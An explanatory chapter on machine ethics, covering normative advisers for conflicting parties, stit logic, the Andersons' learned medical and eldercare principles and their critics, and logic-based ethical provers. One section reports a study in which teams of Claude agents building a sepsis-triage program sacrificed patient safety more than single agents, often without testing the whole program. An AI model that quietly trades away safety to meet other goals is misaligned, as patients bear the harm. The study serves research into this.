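BOID puts all obligations into one component, but a machine may receive obligations from several parties who disagree. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) proposes an adviser for such cases that represents each party by a separate set of norms and builds arguments from those norms.

Their example is a house whose sensors detect that a teenager is smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. The house can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. It has five arguments to consider:

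- **The parents:** smoking marijuana is bad behaviour, so the house should alert the parents, and after that it should not alert the police.
- **The manufacturer:** the company should do good to its customers, so the house should not report them to the police unless the law requires it.
- **The law:** a minor who smokes marijuana is acting illegally, so the house should alert the police.
- **The teenager:** smoking for a medical purpose does not count as illegal.
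- **The sensors:** the smoking is recreational.

The last argument defeats the teenager's. The law's argument and the parents' argument attack each other, as do the law's and the manufacturer's. This leaves two consistent positions, one for alerting the police and one against. If the smoking had been medical, the teenager's argument would have defeated the law's, and the house would have alerted only the parents.

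To choose between the two positions, Liao and colleagues attach values to the norms and assume a ranking of them: legality first, then responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to customers and, last, health. Under one method of comparison, a position wins if, for every value on the other side, it has one that ranks at least as high. Because legality ranks highest, the house alerts the police under this method. Moving responsibility above legality would reverse that result. A second method in effect compares the lowest value on each side, which is health for both, so the result is a tie. The arguments show what the parties disagree about, but the winner depends on the ranking, which Liao and colleagues openly take as given. They suggest that certification authorities could supply rankings, and that users could choose their own for systems that are not critical.

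The 2023 version has no fixed ranking of values. Liao and colleagues instead look for a recommendation without conflicting obligations at four levels:

1. The adviser considers each party's norms separately.
2. It puts the parties' arguments together and works out which defeat which.
3. It pools the norms, so that a single argument can use norms from several parties.
4. It applies rules of its own about whose norms take priority in which situation.

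In one example, a smart speaker overhears a serious threat to society. Pooling the norms at first adds a conflict. Under the manufacturer's norms, a company registered in Norway counts as doing business there, and the law requires such companies to comply with European data-protection rules. Together, these norms create a duty to comply, which conflicts with the manufacturer's norm that the speaker should collect data about the threat without permission. At the fourth level, the speaker reports what it heard because a rule ranks the law above the household when there is a threat.

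Whoever writes the rules for the fourth level has a great deal of power, and Liao and colleagues leave each field of application to determine where those rules come from. The method makes that power visible because the adviser can explain which argument defeated which and whose priority decided the outcome. The parties must also foresee the sensitive situations, since the adviser cannot advise where no norm applies. Alcaraz has used a similar adviser to train a reinforcement-learning agent.

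### Who has to see to it?

A norm may also leave open which agent has to act on it. "Any patient who calls ought to get help" has the form Op, which describes how things ought to be without naming an agent. Stit logic (short for "sees to it that"), which Nuel Belnap and other philosophers developed from the 1980s, adds agents. It models time as branching into many possible futures, some of which an agent's choice rules out. The agent sees to it that p if p holds in every future that its choice leaves open, whatever the other agents do. Many versions also require that p was not already inevitable.

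Suppose only Anna calls, and two robots, R1 and R2, can each go to her or stay where they are. The numbers measure how good each outcome is. Sending both robots is slightly worse than sending one because other work then has to wait.

| | R2 goes | R2 stays |
|---|---|---|
| **R1 goes** | 8 | 10 |
| **R1 stays** | 10 | 0 |

If R1 goes, R1 sees to it that Anna gets help. If R1 stays and R2 goes, Anna still gets help, but R1 has not seen to it.

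It ought to be that Anna gets help, since she gets it in both of the best outcomes. We might express R1's own duty by putting O in front of the new operator: "it ought to be that R1 sees to it that Anna gets help". This is false, because R1 stays in one of the best outcomes. The same statement about R2 is false for the same reason. So somebody ought to help Anna, but neither robot in particular has the duty.

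John Horty argued that this way of writing an agent's duty is wrong in any case. Suppose a gambler can either keep $5 or bet it and end up with $10 or nothing. In the best outcome the gambler bets and wins, so it ought to be that the gambler bets. That doesn't mean the gambler ought to bet, because winning is outside the gambler's control. Horty compares choices instead of outcomes. One choice beats another if it never does worse, whatever happens outside the agent's control, and sometimes does better. An agent ought to see to it that p if every unbeaten choice guarantees p. Neither betting nor keeping the money beats the other, so the gambler has no duty to bet.

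Horty's definition doesn't change the result in Anna's case. Going is better for R1 if R2 stays and worse if R2 goes, so neither choice is better whatever R2 does, and R1 has no duty to go. But the robots as a group ought to see to it that Anna gets help, because a robot goes to her in both of their best joint choices. The hospital can give one robot the duty by naming it in the rule.

### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

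In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found a comparable gap in teams of language-model agents. They used five of Anthropic's Claude models and gave each task either to one agent or to a team running on the same model. In the two programming tasks, a team had one manager, which divided up the work, and eight programmers.

In the first task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of at least $1,445 across all 100, so no program could meet both goals.

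Teams usually sacrificed more safety than single agents. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught averaged 59 percentage points lower for a team's program than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In the second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A model's gap on one task is therefore a poor predictor of its gap on another.

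Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked and ran each model about 30 times in each arrangement. The table shows the gain in safety over an ordinary team, in percentage points, with all five models pooled.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
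| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the whole system and able to change any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The combination was the most reliable arrangement. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The group chat's gain on sepsis and the lead's gain on news could be due to chance.

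To find out why, the researchers had one of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the transcripts. Agents in sepsis teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, notice that it was missing patients or try to fix it. These differences statistically account for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents and 76% of the benefit of having a lead, but only 6% of the benefit of the document. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document simply made the agents more cautious. On the news task, the same behaviours explain only 16% of the gap. The researchers randomly assigned the arrangements but not the behaviours, so the experiment gives stronger evidence that the arrangements changed safety than it does about why.

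The wording of the norm seems to matter a good deal. In one arrangement, the researchers told every programmer that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix problems in any module, but this did not reliably help. Giving a similar duty to one named agent helped much more on the sepsis task. This result fits the stit analysis, in which a duty that any of several agents could fulfil may belong to none of them, but it is not a clean test because the two sets of instructions also differed in other ways. Results from ten further tasks, in which agents wrote consulting proposals, point the same way for one older model, Opus 4.1. Adding an independent ethics lead brought its teams above the level of a single agent. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues also found that a designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped agents that shared a budget.

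The study supports explicit norms only in the loose sense of English sentences in the agents' instructions, which the agents could ignore. No theorem prover derived the norms' consequences, and no mechanism blocked or punished violations. The experiment therefore does not show whether writing the same duties in a deontic logic would have made the teams safer.

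## How did the Andersons' programs learn to weigh prima facie duties?

A designer who gives a machine several duties usually decides which one prevails when they conflict. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wanted a program to learn which duty prevails from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. They took their idea of a duty from W. D. Ross, who doubted that any general rule could determine how to weigh duties against each other.

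### W. D. Ross's seven duties

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, argued against two simpler theories. Immanuel Kant held that certain duties, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, have no exceptions. G. E. Moore held that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible. Ross thought promises were a problem for both. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose may break the promise to prevent a serious accident, so the duty has exceptions. But suppose keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else. Moore's theory requires breaking it. Ross expected most people to think that only a much larger gain could justify breaking the promise.

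Ross concluded that duties rest on several different kinds of fact, and suggested seven:

- **Fidelity:** keeping promises, including the implicit promise not to lie that a person makes by entering a conversation.
- **Reparation:** making up for one's own wrongful acts.
- **Gratitude:** returning the services of others.
- **Justice:** seeing that people are happy in proportion to their merit.
- **Beneficence:** improving the condition of others.
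- **Self-improvement:** improving one's own virtue or intelligence.
- **Non-maleficence:** not harming others.

Ross did not claim the list was complete. Later in the chapter he groups justice and self-improvement under a general duty to produce good, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) therefore lists five basic duties.

All of these are prima facie duties. An act is a prima facie duty if it has a feature, such as keeping a promise, that would make it a duty if it had no other morally significant features. Ross apologised for the Latin phrase, which means "at first sight" and wrongly suggests that the duty may turn out to be an illusion. A person's actual duty, which Ross calls duty proper, depends on all the features of the act together. Ross compares this to gravity, where a body tends to move towards each body that attracts it, but its actual movement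 depends on all the forces acting on it.

A prima facie duty still has effects when another duty outweighs it. Ross holds that someone who breaks a promise to relieve another person's distress feels compunction and ought to make it up somehow to the person they promised. In defeasible deontic logic, by contrast, a defeated rule leaves no duty to make amends.

Ross held that the right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. He gave a great deal of weight to fidelity, reparation and gratitude, and thought that not harming people is more binding than doing them good, so we may not kill one person to keep another alive. He saw no other general rules for comparing duties and quoted Aristotle's remark that "the decision rests with perception". A person has to study the situation and form an opinion. Ross considered the general principles as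 self-evident as the axioms of mathematics, but thought that nobody could be certain of a verdict on a particular act. Judging an act is like judging a poem, since nobody deduces a poem's overall beauty from a list of its merits and defects.

Critics found this unsatisfying. The political philosopher John Rawls complained in 1971 that without criteria for weighing principles against one another, rational discussion comes to an end. Ross had already answered a similar objection by pointing out that Moore's theory has the same gap, since someone who must choose between producing knowledge and producing pleasure also has to rely on an opinion about which is the greater good. This is a fair reply to Moore, but it doesn't give a programmer a way to weigh duties.

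### Turning a dilemma into numbers

The Andersons began with utilitarianism, which supplies a decision procedure. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program called JEREMY, after Jeremy Bentham. For each person an action affects, the user estimates the pleasure or displeasure on a scale from 2 to −2 and its likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. JEREMY multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the results. An action that is very likely to please one person somewhat (0.8 × 1) and somewhat likely to displease another very much (0.5 × −2) scores −0.2. Anderson and colleagues abandoned utilitarianism because it can justify sacrificing one person for the benefit of others.

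The Andersons preferred Ross's theory but worried that people who rely on intuition to settle conflicts between duties can rationalise doing whatever they like. They therefore followed Rawls's method of "reflective equilibrium", moving back and forth between verdicts on cases and general principles. They collected cases on which ethicists agree, had a program find a principle that fitted them, and then tested the principle on further cases.

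Their first system of this kind, MedEthEx, advises on a single medical dilemma. A health worker has recommended a treatment, and a competent adult patient has refused it. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for the patient's autonomy. The third comes from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, not from Ross's list. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

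Both actions receive a score for each duty:

- **Non-maleficence.** If refusing the treatment would probably lead to severe harm, trying again scores +2 and accepting scores −2. If it would lead to some harm, the scores are +1 and −1, and if to none, both are 0.
- **Beneficence.** The scores work in the same way for how much the treatment would improve the patient's life.
- **Autonomy.** Trying again always scores −1, because it questions the patient's wishes but never forces treatment on anyone. Accepting scores +2 if the worker believes the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 otherwise.

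Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy give 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases. Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of them. The verdicts came from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist. The table lists the three scores in the order non-maleficence, beneficence, autonomy, and the last column shows the better action's scores minus the worse action's.

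| Case | Try again | Accept | Better action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| 2. Refuses a drug that only relieves the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| 3. Refuses chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, in the mistaken belief that the cancer has gone | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | try again | +2, +2, −2 |
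| 4. Refuses simple surgery for a disfiguring growth, having given up hope of a normal life | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | try again | 0, +4, −2 |

### The rule that MedEthEx learned

MedEthEx finds a principle through inductive logic programming, a technique for learning logical rules from examples. The program receives positive examples, in which the first action is better than the second, and negative examples, in which it is not. Swapping the two actions in a positive example gives a negative one, so the first case also yields the negative example (+4, +4, −3). The program then looks for a rule that is true of every positive example and of no negative one.

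The rule consists of clauses, each of which sets a minimum for the three differences. One action is better than another if the differences between them meet all the minimums in at least one clause. MedEthEx learned four clauses:

| Clause | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | any | at least 3 |
| 2 | at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 |
| 3 | at least 1 | any | at least −2 |
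| 4 | any | at least 3 | at least −2 |

Under the first clause, the worker should always accept a fully autonomous refusal, since only such a refusal produces a difference of 3 for autonomy. Under the second clause, the worker should also accept a less than fully autonomous refusal if it risks no harm and at most a modest loss of benefit. The other two clauses favour trying again if there is any harm to prevent or a great benefit to gain. Anderson and colleagues summarise this as a rule that a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would violate non-maleficence at all or beneficence severely.

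Suppose a new patient refuses an injection because of an irrational fear of needles. Going without it would probably cause severe harm, but the injection would not otherwise improve the patient's life. Trying again scores (+2, 0, −1) and accepting scores (−2, 0, +1). Subtracting the second from the first gives (+4, 0, −2), which satisfies the third clause. The reverse subtraction gives (−4, 0, +2), which satisfies no clause, so MedEthEx advises trying again. If the patient had refused on settled religious grounds, the autonomy difference in favour of accepting would have been 3, and the first clause would have required the worker to accept the refusal.

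Across all 18 cases, the worker should accept the nine fully autonomous refusals and two of the others, and try again in the remaining seven. Four examples were enough, but each is the source of one clause, so the choice of examples mattered. Four cases of religious refusal, for instance, would have taught the program nothing about when to try again.

Why not simply give each duty a weight and add up the results? Anderson and colleagues found that fixed weights could not reproduce the verdicts, and the table of cases shows why. Let n, b and a be the weights of non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy:

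1. In case 1, accepting is better, so 3a must be greater than 4n + 4b.
2. In case 3, trying again is better, so 2n + 2b must be greater than 2a, which means that 4n + 4b is greater than 4a.
3. Together, these require 3a to be greater than 4a, which is impossible if autonomy has a positive weight.

Anderson and colleagues also think that the principle supports Ross's view that non-maleficence outweighs beneficence, since any harm justifies trying again, but a loss of benefit does so only if it is large. This support is weak because the two duties don't conflict in any of the 18 cases. Trying again always satisfies both duties at least as well as accepting does. If they did conflict, the rule would contradict itself. Suppose one action is better than another by 2 on non-maleficence, worse by 4 on beneficence, and equal on autonomy. The first action is better under the third clause, but the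 second is better under the fourth.

### EthEl and the medication robot

MedEthEx only gives advice. *ETHEL* (Anderson and Anderson, 2008) applied the approach to elder care, where a machine has to decide for itself when to remind a patient to take medication and when to report a refusal. The Andersons then put the principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics. In *Robot Be Good* (Scientific American, 2010), they wrote that Nao was, to their knowledge, the first robot to base its actions on an ethical principle.

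Nao can find the patient, bring the medicine, talk to the patient and email an overseer, typically a doctor. The overseer enters the time for the medication, the greatest harm missing it could cause, the greatest good taking it could do, and how long it would take for the harm to occur or the benefit to disappear. The robot uses these figures to keep recalculating its scores for the three duties. It reminds the patient once the principle favours doing so. It contacts the overseer only when the patient could be harmed or lose a considerable benefit.

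Suppose that a patient refuses a tablet, and that missing it could cause harm that grows steadily and becomes severe after four hours. At first there is no harm, and reporting the refusal would only intrude on the patient's autonomy. After two hours, failing to act scores −1 for non-maleficence. Any harm is enough to justify reporting the refusal, so the robot emails the doctor.

The principle in *Robot Be Good* is broader than the one MedEthEx learned because it omits the condition that the patient's decision is not fully autonomous. The robot should challenge a decision whenever doing otherwise would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. A health worker who follows MedEthEx would therefore not challenge the patient who refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons, while the robot would report the refusal. This difference may be reasonable,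 since a robot, unlike a doctor, can hardly judge how autonomous a refusal is. But it means that readers can't fully predict what the robot does from the rule MedEthEx learned.

In *Robot Be Good*, the Andersons also imagine a day in the life of a more complete version of EthEl. The robot charges its battery in a corner, then offers to run errands, and breaks off to fetch a nurse for a resident in distress because preventing harm now outweighs doing good. Later work came closer to building such a robot. *A Value Driven Agent* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) describes a robot that detects conditions such as a low battery, a refused medication or a patient who has not moved for a long time, and uses them to fill in a table scoring each possible action on each duty. *Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz) explains how the robot then ranks the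 actions, using the learned principle to compare them two at a time, and carries out the top one. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reports versions for both a simulated and a physical robot.

### GenEth

In MedEthEx, the designers chose the duties and the scales before any learning took place. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents a general program that builds these up in conversation with an ethicist. The ethicist describes a case, names the features that matter, rates how strongly each is present, and says which action is better. GenEth infers a duty to maximise a feature if it is present in the better action, and a duty to minimise it if it is present in the worse one.

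The Andersons' main example is a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, an object is ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. The ethicist names three features: preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. The scores are (1, −1, −1) for taking control and (1, −1, 1) for leaving the driver in control. The ethicist prefers leaving the driver in control, so subtracting the first set of scores from the second gives the positive example, (0, 0, 2), and the reverse gives the negative one, (0, 0, −2).

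GenEth starts with every minimum at its lowest possible value, here −2, so that every example passes. It then raises the minimums until the negative example fails. Raising the minimum for autonomy to −1 is enough.

In the second case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist wants the car to take over. The positive example is (0, 2, −2) and the negative one is (0, −2, 2). The existing clause misclassifies both. GenEth starts again from the lowest values and produces two clauses. The first requires at least −1 for both staying in lane and autonomy, which excludes both negative examples but also the new positive one. The second covers that positive example by requiring only at least 1 for staying in lane.

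If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth detects the contradiction and prompts the ethicist to distinguish the cases by adding a feature or using a finer scale. In the third case, a driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital, and the ethicist adds features for keeping to the speed limit and for preventing imminent harm to people. After six cases the principle has five clauses, and the system can trace each clause to the cases that produced it. A car could therefore cite a clause and the verdict behind it if asked why it took control.

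The Andersons say that such a principle can put a list of actions in order, but fitting the training cases doesn't guarantee this. Under one of the five clauses, an action is preferable if it is at least one point better at staying in lane, and under another, if it is at least one point better at preventing a collision. Suppose the car would stay in lane and hit an object, while the driver is about to swerve around it. Each action is then preferable to the other, so they can't be put in order. The Andersons acknowledge that six cases don't cover everything such a system would face and expect further cases to refine the principle, but swerving to avoid an obstacle is an ordinary situation for a car.

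### The Ethical Turing Test

To evaluate GenEth, the Andersons adapted Alan Turing's test, in which a judge compares a machine's answers with a person's. They gave ethicists 28 multiple-choice dilemmas and counted how often each ethicist chose the action that followed from the learned principle. The dilemmas covered medication reminders, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. GenEth had trained on about 60% of them.

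Five judges, including the project's own ethicist, gave 140 answers, of which 123 (88%) agreed with the system's. The ethicist agreed every time. Two of the others disagreed on three dilemmas each, one on four, and one on seven. All five judges agreed with the system on 17 dilemmas, and a majority did on the other 11.

Without the project's ethicist, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%, still far above the half expected from guessing between two options. But the result is less impressive because a high proportion of the dilemmas were training cases. The system reproduces the verdicts it was given for those cases, so the judges are mostly confirming that they agree with the original ethicists. Only about 11 dilemmas tested whether the principle extends to new cases. The Andersons suggest that agreement would rise if they reworded the questions to bring out the relevant features.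 It probably would, but the judges would then be less likely to notice a feature the designers had missed.

The judges disagreed most about refused treatments, the dilemma MedEthEx had trained on. In 2006, Anderson and colleagues had chosen medicine partly because biomedical ethicists agree with one another more than other applied ethicists do. By 2014, the Andersons considered the refused-treatment dilemma less suitable for an autonomous machine than the other three because it is so ethically sensitive.

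### Who assigns the scores?

A health worker can apply the learned principle only after somebody has decided how severe the harm is and whether the refusal is fully autonomous. Those decisions can be harder than weighing the duties. MedEthEx helps by presenting questions that ethicists prepared and converting the user's answers into scores. GenEth can also reveal a missing feature when verdicts conflict. Two careful users of either program could still score the same patient differently, and a one-point difference can reverse the advice. For example, if a user decides that the patient with the virus in case 2 risks even slight harm, MedEthEx will recommend trying again.

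The scale also affects what the program learns. The proof that fixed weights cannot fit the verdicts depends on a score of +2 for accepting a fully autonomous refusal. If the designers had chosen +6, weights of 11 for non-maleficence, 6 for beneficence and 10 for autonomy would have reproduced all 18 verdicts. In the hardest case, with severe harm and a great benefit at stake, autonomy would outweigh the other two duties combined by 70 to 68. The failure of fixed weights therefore reflects the Andersons' scoring, and not necessarily how the duties are related.

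Hooker and Kim make a related objection to scoring autonomy in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018). Suppose a company could raise its share price by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison, benefiting 10,000 shareholders by one point each. They argue that the system would have to score the violation of the manager's autonomy at −10,001 to forbid this. If there were only one shareholder, a score of −2 would be enough. But the value of the manager's autonomy surely does not depend on how many people would profit from violating it.

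This would be a serious problem if the Andersons' programs added scores together, but they compare each duty's score with a minimum. MedEthEx's first clause protects a fully autonomous refusal however much good the treatment would do, and a clause could protect the manager in the same way. The stronger part of the objection is that the system contains no account of what autonomy is, only a number that someone has entered.

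### What if the ethicists disagree, or are wrong?

The Andersons' method needs agreed verdicts to learn from. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, expect ethicists to agree in many of the areas where autonomous machines will work, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. The Andersons think machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree.

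Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may have to act anyway, since not choosing is also a choice. Whether it must act depends on how much time there is. A robot that reminds patients to take their tablets can usually refer a difficult case to a nurse. In one of GenEth's driving cases, a pedestrian is in front of the car and the driver has not begun to brake, so there is no time to consult anyone.

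Hooker and Kim also doubt that agreement among ethicists is worth much. Experiments have found that morally irrelevant details of a situation affect people's moral intuitions. The Andersons answer that ethicists have an expertise that comes from thinking long and deeply about such matters. Hooker and Kim cite a review as evidence that professionals do no better than ordinary people, but their charge remains largely unproved because, as they concede in a footnote, the review compared ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and did not study their intuitions directly.

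Another of their arguments is that engineers build self-driving cars because human drivers make mistakes, so if our moral intuitions are also unreliable, a machine should not depend on them. But most of the errors that cause accidents are made by tired or distracted people with only a second to react. An ethicist who judges a case in advance, with time to compare it with others, is in a much better position. Ross would add that we have nothing else to go on, because the convictions of thoughtful people serve as the data of ethics, as observations do in science.

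### Hooker and Kim's alternative

Hooker and Kim propose to derive a machine's rules from the idea that people act for reasons. They write an action plan as "if these reasons apply, do this" and apply three tests to it.

Their first test resembles Kant's. If my reasons justify an act, they must justify it for everyone who has the same reasons, so I have to ask whether my plan would still work if everyone followed it. Suppose a customer steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons did the same, the shop would lock up its watches and nobody could get away with it. The plan undermines its own reasons, so it fails. In symbols, a plan with reasons C and action A passes for an agent a only if

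◇P(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)))

Here P means "it is physically possible that", not "it is permitted that", and ◇ means "the agent can rationally believe that". The formula requires that the agent can rationally believe it could have these reasons and carry out the act while everyone with the same reasons also carried it out.

The second test protects autonomy, which one agent violates by interfering with another's action plan. Suppose you plan to cross the road when no cars are coming. I interfere with your plan if I pull you back from an empty road, but not if I pull you out of the path of a car you haven't seen, because you never planned to cross in front of one. The third test is utilitarian and requires the agent to choose a plan that it can rationally believe does at least as much good as any other plan that passes the first two tests.

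Hooker and Kim apply their own tests to one of the Andersons' medication cases. A patient refuses a medicine that would make them slightly more comfortable, and the machine must decide whether to notify the overseer. On the Andersons' scores, notifying is (0, +1, −2) and not notifying is (0, −1, +2), so the machine should not notify. Hooker and Kim argue that notifying does not violate autonomy. The patient may dislike it, but a preference is not an action plan, and telling the overseer does not stop the patient from doing anything. Since notifying brings more benefit, it is the better choice under their tests. If the institution withdrew privileges from patients who refused medication, notifying could interfere with a patient's plans, and the machine would need the patient's informed consent in advance.

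This definition describes autonomy more precisely than a score of −2 does, and it shows where the disagreement lies. But it may still depend on intuition. Many people would think that a patient has some claim to keep a minor refusal private, and the definition excludes that claim from autonomy. People who reject the definition for this reason are relying on an intuition, and people who accept it seem to be as well.

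The first test also depends on how we describe the reasons. Hooker and Kim imagine an ambulance driver who uses the siren to get to a meeting with the boss on time. If the driver's reasons are "I am late to meet my boss and the traffic is heavy", they occur together so rarely that everyone could act on them without noticeably affecting the city. To prevent the driver from passing the test this way, Hooker and Kim require the most general description that is true of the driver's reasoning, such as "it is really important to be on time". A person must still find that description, and a programmer who wants a rule to pass has a motive to describe its reasons narrowly. Hooker and Kim accept that humans have to do this work, but regard it as a matter of fact rather than moral judgment.

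### Can a principle hold from one case to the next?

Particularists, of whom the philosopher Jonathan Dancy is the best known, object to the project more fundamentally. Ross held that a feature such as keeping a promise always counts in favour of an act, even if other features outweigh it. Particularists deny this too, arguing that a feature that counts for an act in one case can count against it or be irrelevant in another, so no principle drawn from old cases can safely be used to decide new ones.

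In the 1930s, W. A. Pickard-Cambridge put to Ross the case of a rich miser who pretends to be a pauper and persuades a man to promise him money. Most people think the man has no reason to pay once he discovers the fraud. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ross replied that the miser had broken an implied agreement to tell the truth, so the promise was void. A particularist has the simpler explanation that the promise happens to count for nothing in these circumstances.

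The design of the Andersons' programs builds in Ross's view that a morally relevant feature always counts in the same direction. Each clause contains only minimums, so making an action better on some duty can never make it less preferable. If a feature can count for an action in one case and against it in another, no set of clauses in this form will capture it. Canavotto and Horty's precedents rest on a similar assumption, since a factor in them always favours the same side.

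The Andersons could reply that they need only a rule for one dilemma with 18 possible cases, not a principle for all of morality. Such a rule may hold even if particularists are right about ethics in general. It is also a smaller claim than the one Ross rejected, which was that general rules could rank the duties. And if a feature seems to count for an action in one case and against it in another, the ethicist can divide it in two, for example by distinguishing honest promises from those obtained by fraud.

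That reply works only if the divisions eventually stop. If every new case might require another feature, the principle only records past verdicts and can't be relied on for the next one. Researchers could measure how soon the list of features stops changing in each area. In GenEth's driving example, the third case added two features, and the fourth and fifth required wider scales. Six cases are too few to tell whether the process was nearly complete. The Andersons call the program's verdicts on untested cases provisional.

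### Learning from preferences without a readable rule

Developers of language models also train them on comparisons, but keep no clauses. People, or other models, look at two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developers then commonly train a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a single score r, so that the preferred answers tend to score higher. In a standard version, the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

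1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores two points more than B, for example, the model predicts that people will prefer A about 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly.

This method avoids several of the Andersons' difficulties. Nobody has to list the duties or score an answer on each one, so it can cover almost any kind of request. It can also learn from people who disagree, because it predicts how often they will prefer an answer, whereas GenEth treats opposite verdicts on the same scores as a contradiction to resolve. Because the reward model gives each answer a single number, it cannot rank each of two answers above the other, as the clauses for the swerving car do.

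The Andersons chose inductive logic programming over statistical methods partly because statistical methods don't explain their decisions. They compared it with support vector machines, which separate examples into classes and can handle complicated patterns but reveal almost nothing about why they classified a case as they did. They also thought that logical rules suited a field with few agreed examples. Preference learning needs far more comparisons than the four that trained MedEthEx, and it produces a set of weights rather than a readable rule.

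MedEthEx's readability requires a person to first reduce each patient to three numbers, but it also makes errors easier to find. Anyone can compare the third and fourth clauses and see that they conflict when preventing harm and doing good favor different actions. To find a similar flaw in a reward model, a developer would have to think of the right pair of answers and test it.

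## What other machines were built on explicit moral rules?

The Andersons' programs learned their principles from ethicists' judgments. Most other builders of ethical machines wrote the principles themselves or took them from existing law, and focused on making machines follow them.

### Proving what a code of ethics leads to

In 2005, Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello proposed that a robot should act only if it can prove that its ethical code permits the action. They based their logic on John Horty's account of duty, which compares the outcomes of an agent's choices for each way the other agents might act. Yuko Murakami had already found axioms for this account, as *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) notes. Arkoudas and colleagues turned the axioms into step-by-step rules of proof and implemented them in a prover called Athena.

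Their main example is a hospital ward with two robots and two patients, one on life support and one who needs expensive pain relief. Under a harsh utilitarian code, one robot would switch off the life support so that surgeons could use the patient's organs, and the other would withhold the painkillers to save money. Before the robots start work, the hospital can use the prover to work out what will happen if they obey a given code. *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (2015) uses standard deontic logic for codes of this kind and checks them with Hyper, an existing general-purpose prover, which makes the checks easier to add to other software.

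These systems describe what agents do, but many moral principles also depend on what an agent knows or intends. Bringsjord's group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute therefore developed the deontic cognitive event calculus. It has operators for knowledge, belief, desire and intention, a two-place operator for conditional obligation, and axioms for how events change the world.

Ordinary logic can produce false conclusions about what someone knows. Suppose a detective knows that the killer is whoever owns the knife, but doesn't know that Moe owns it. Ordinary logic lets us replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" anywhere, which would imply that the detective knows Moe is the killer. The group's prover, ShadowProver, prevents this by replacing each statement about knowledge or duty with a single symbol that has no internal parts. It then runs a fast ordinary prover on the result, applies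 the special rules for knowledge and duty, and repeats these two steps.

### Double effect and the trolley

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, used the calculus to formalise an old principle about actions that have both good and bad effects. In their version, such an action is permissible if it meets five conditions:

1. The action is not forbidden in itself.
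2. Its benefits exceed its harms by more than a set amount.
3. The agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
5. The agent would prefer not to have to perform the action at all.

They tested the principle on two versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill two people, Paul and Petra. In the first version, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person, Piet. In the second, the agent can stop the trolley only by pushing Piet in front of it, which will kill him. Each death counts as −1, and the benefits must exceed the harms by more than 0.5.

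| Condition | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Not forbidden | met | met |
| 2. Enough net benefit | met | met |
| 3. No bad intention | met | met |
| 4. Harm not a means | met | **not met** |
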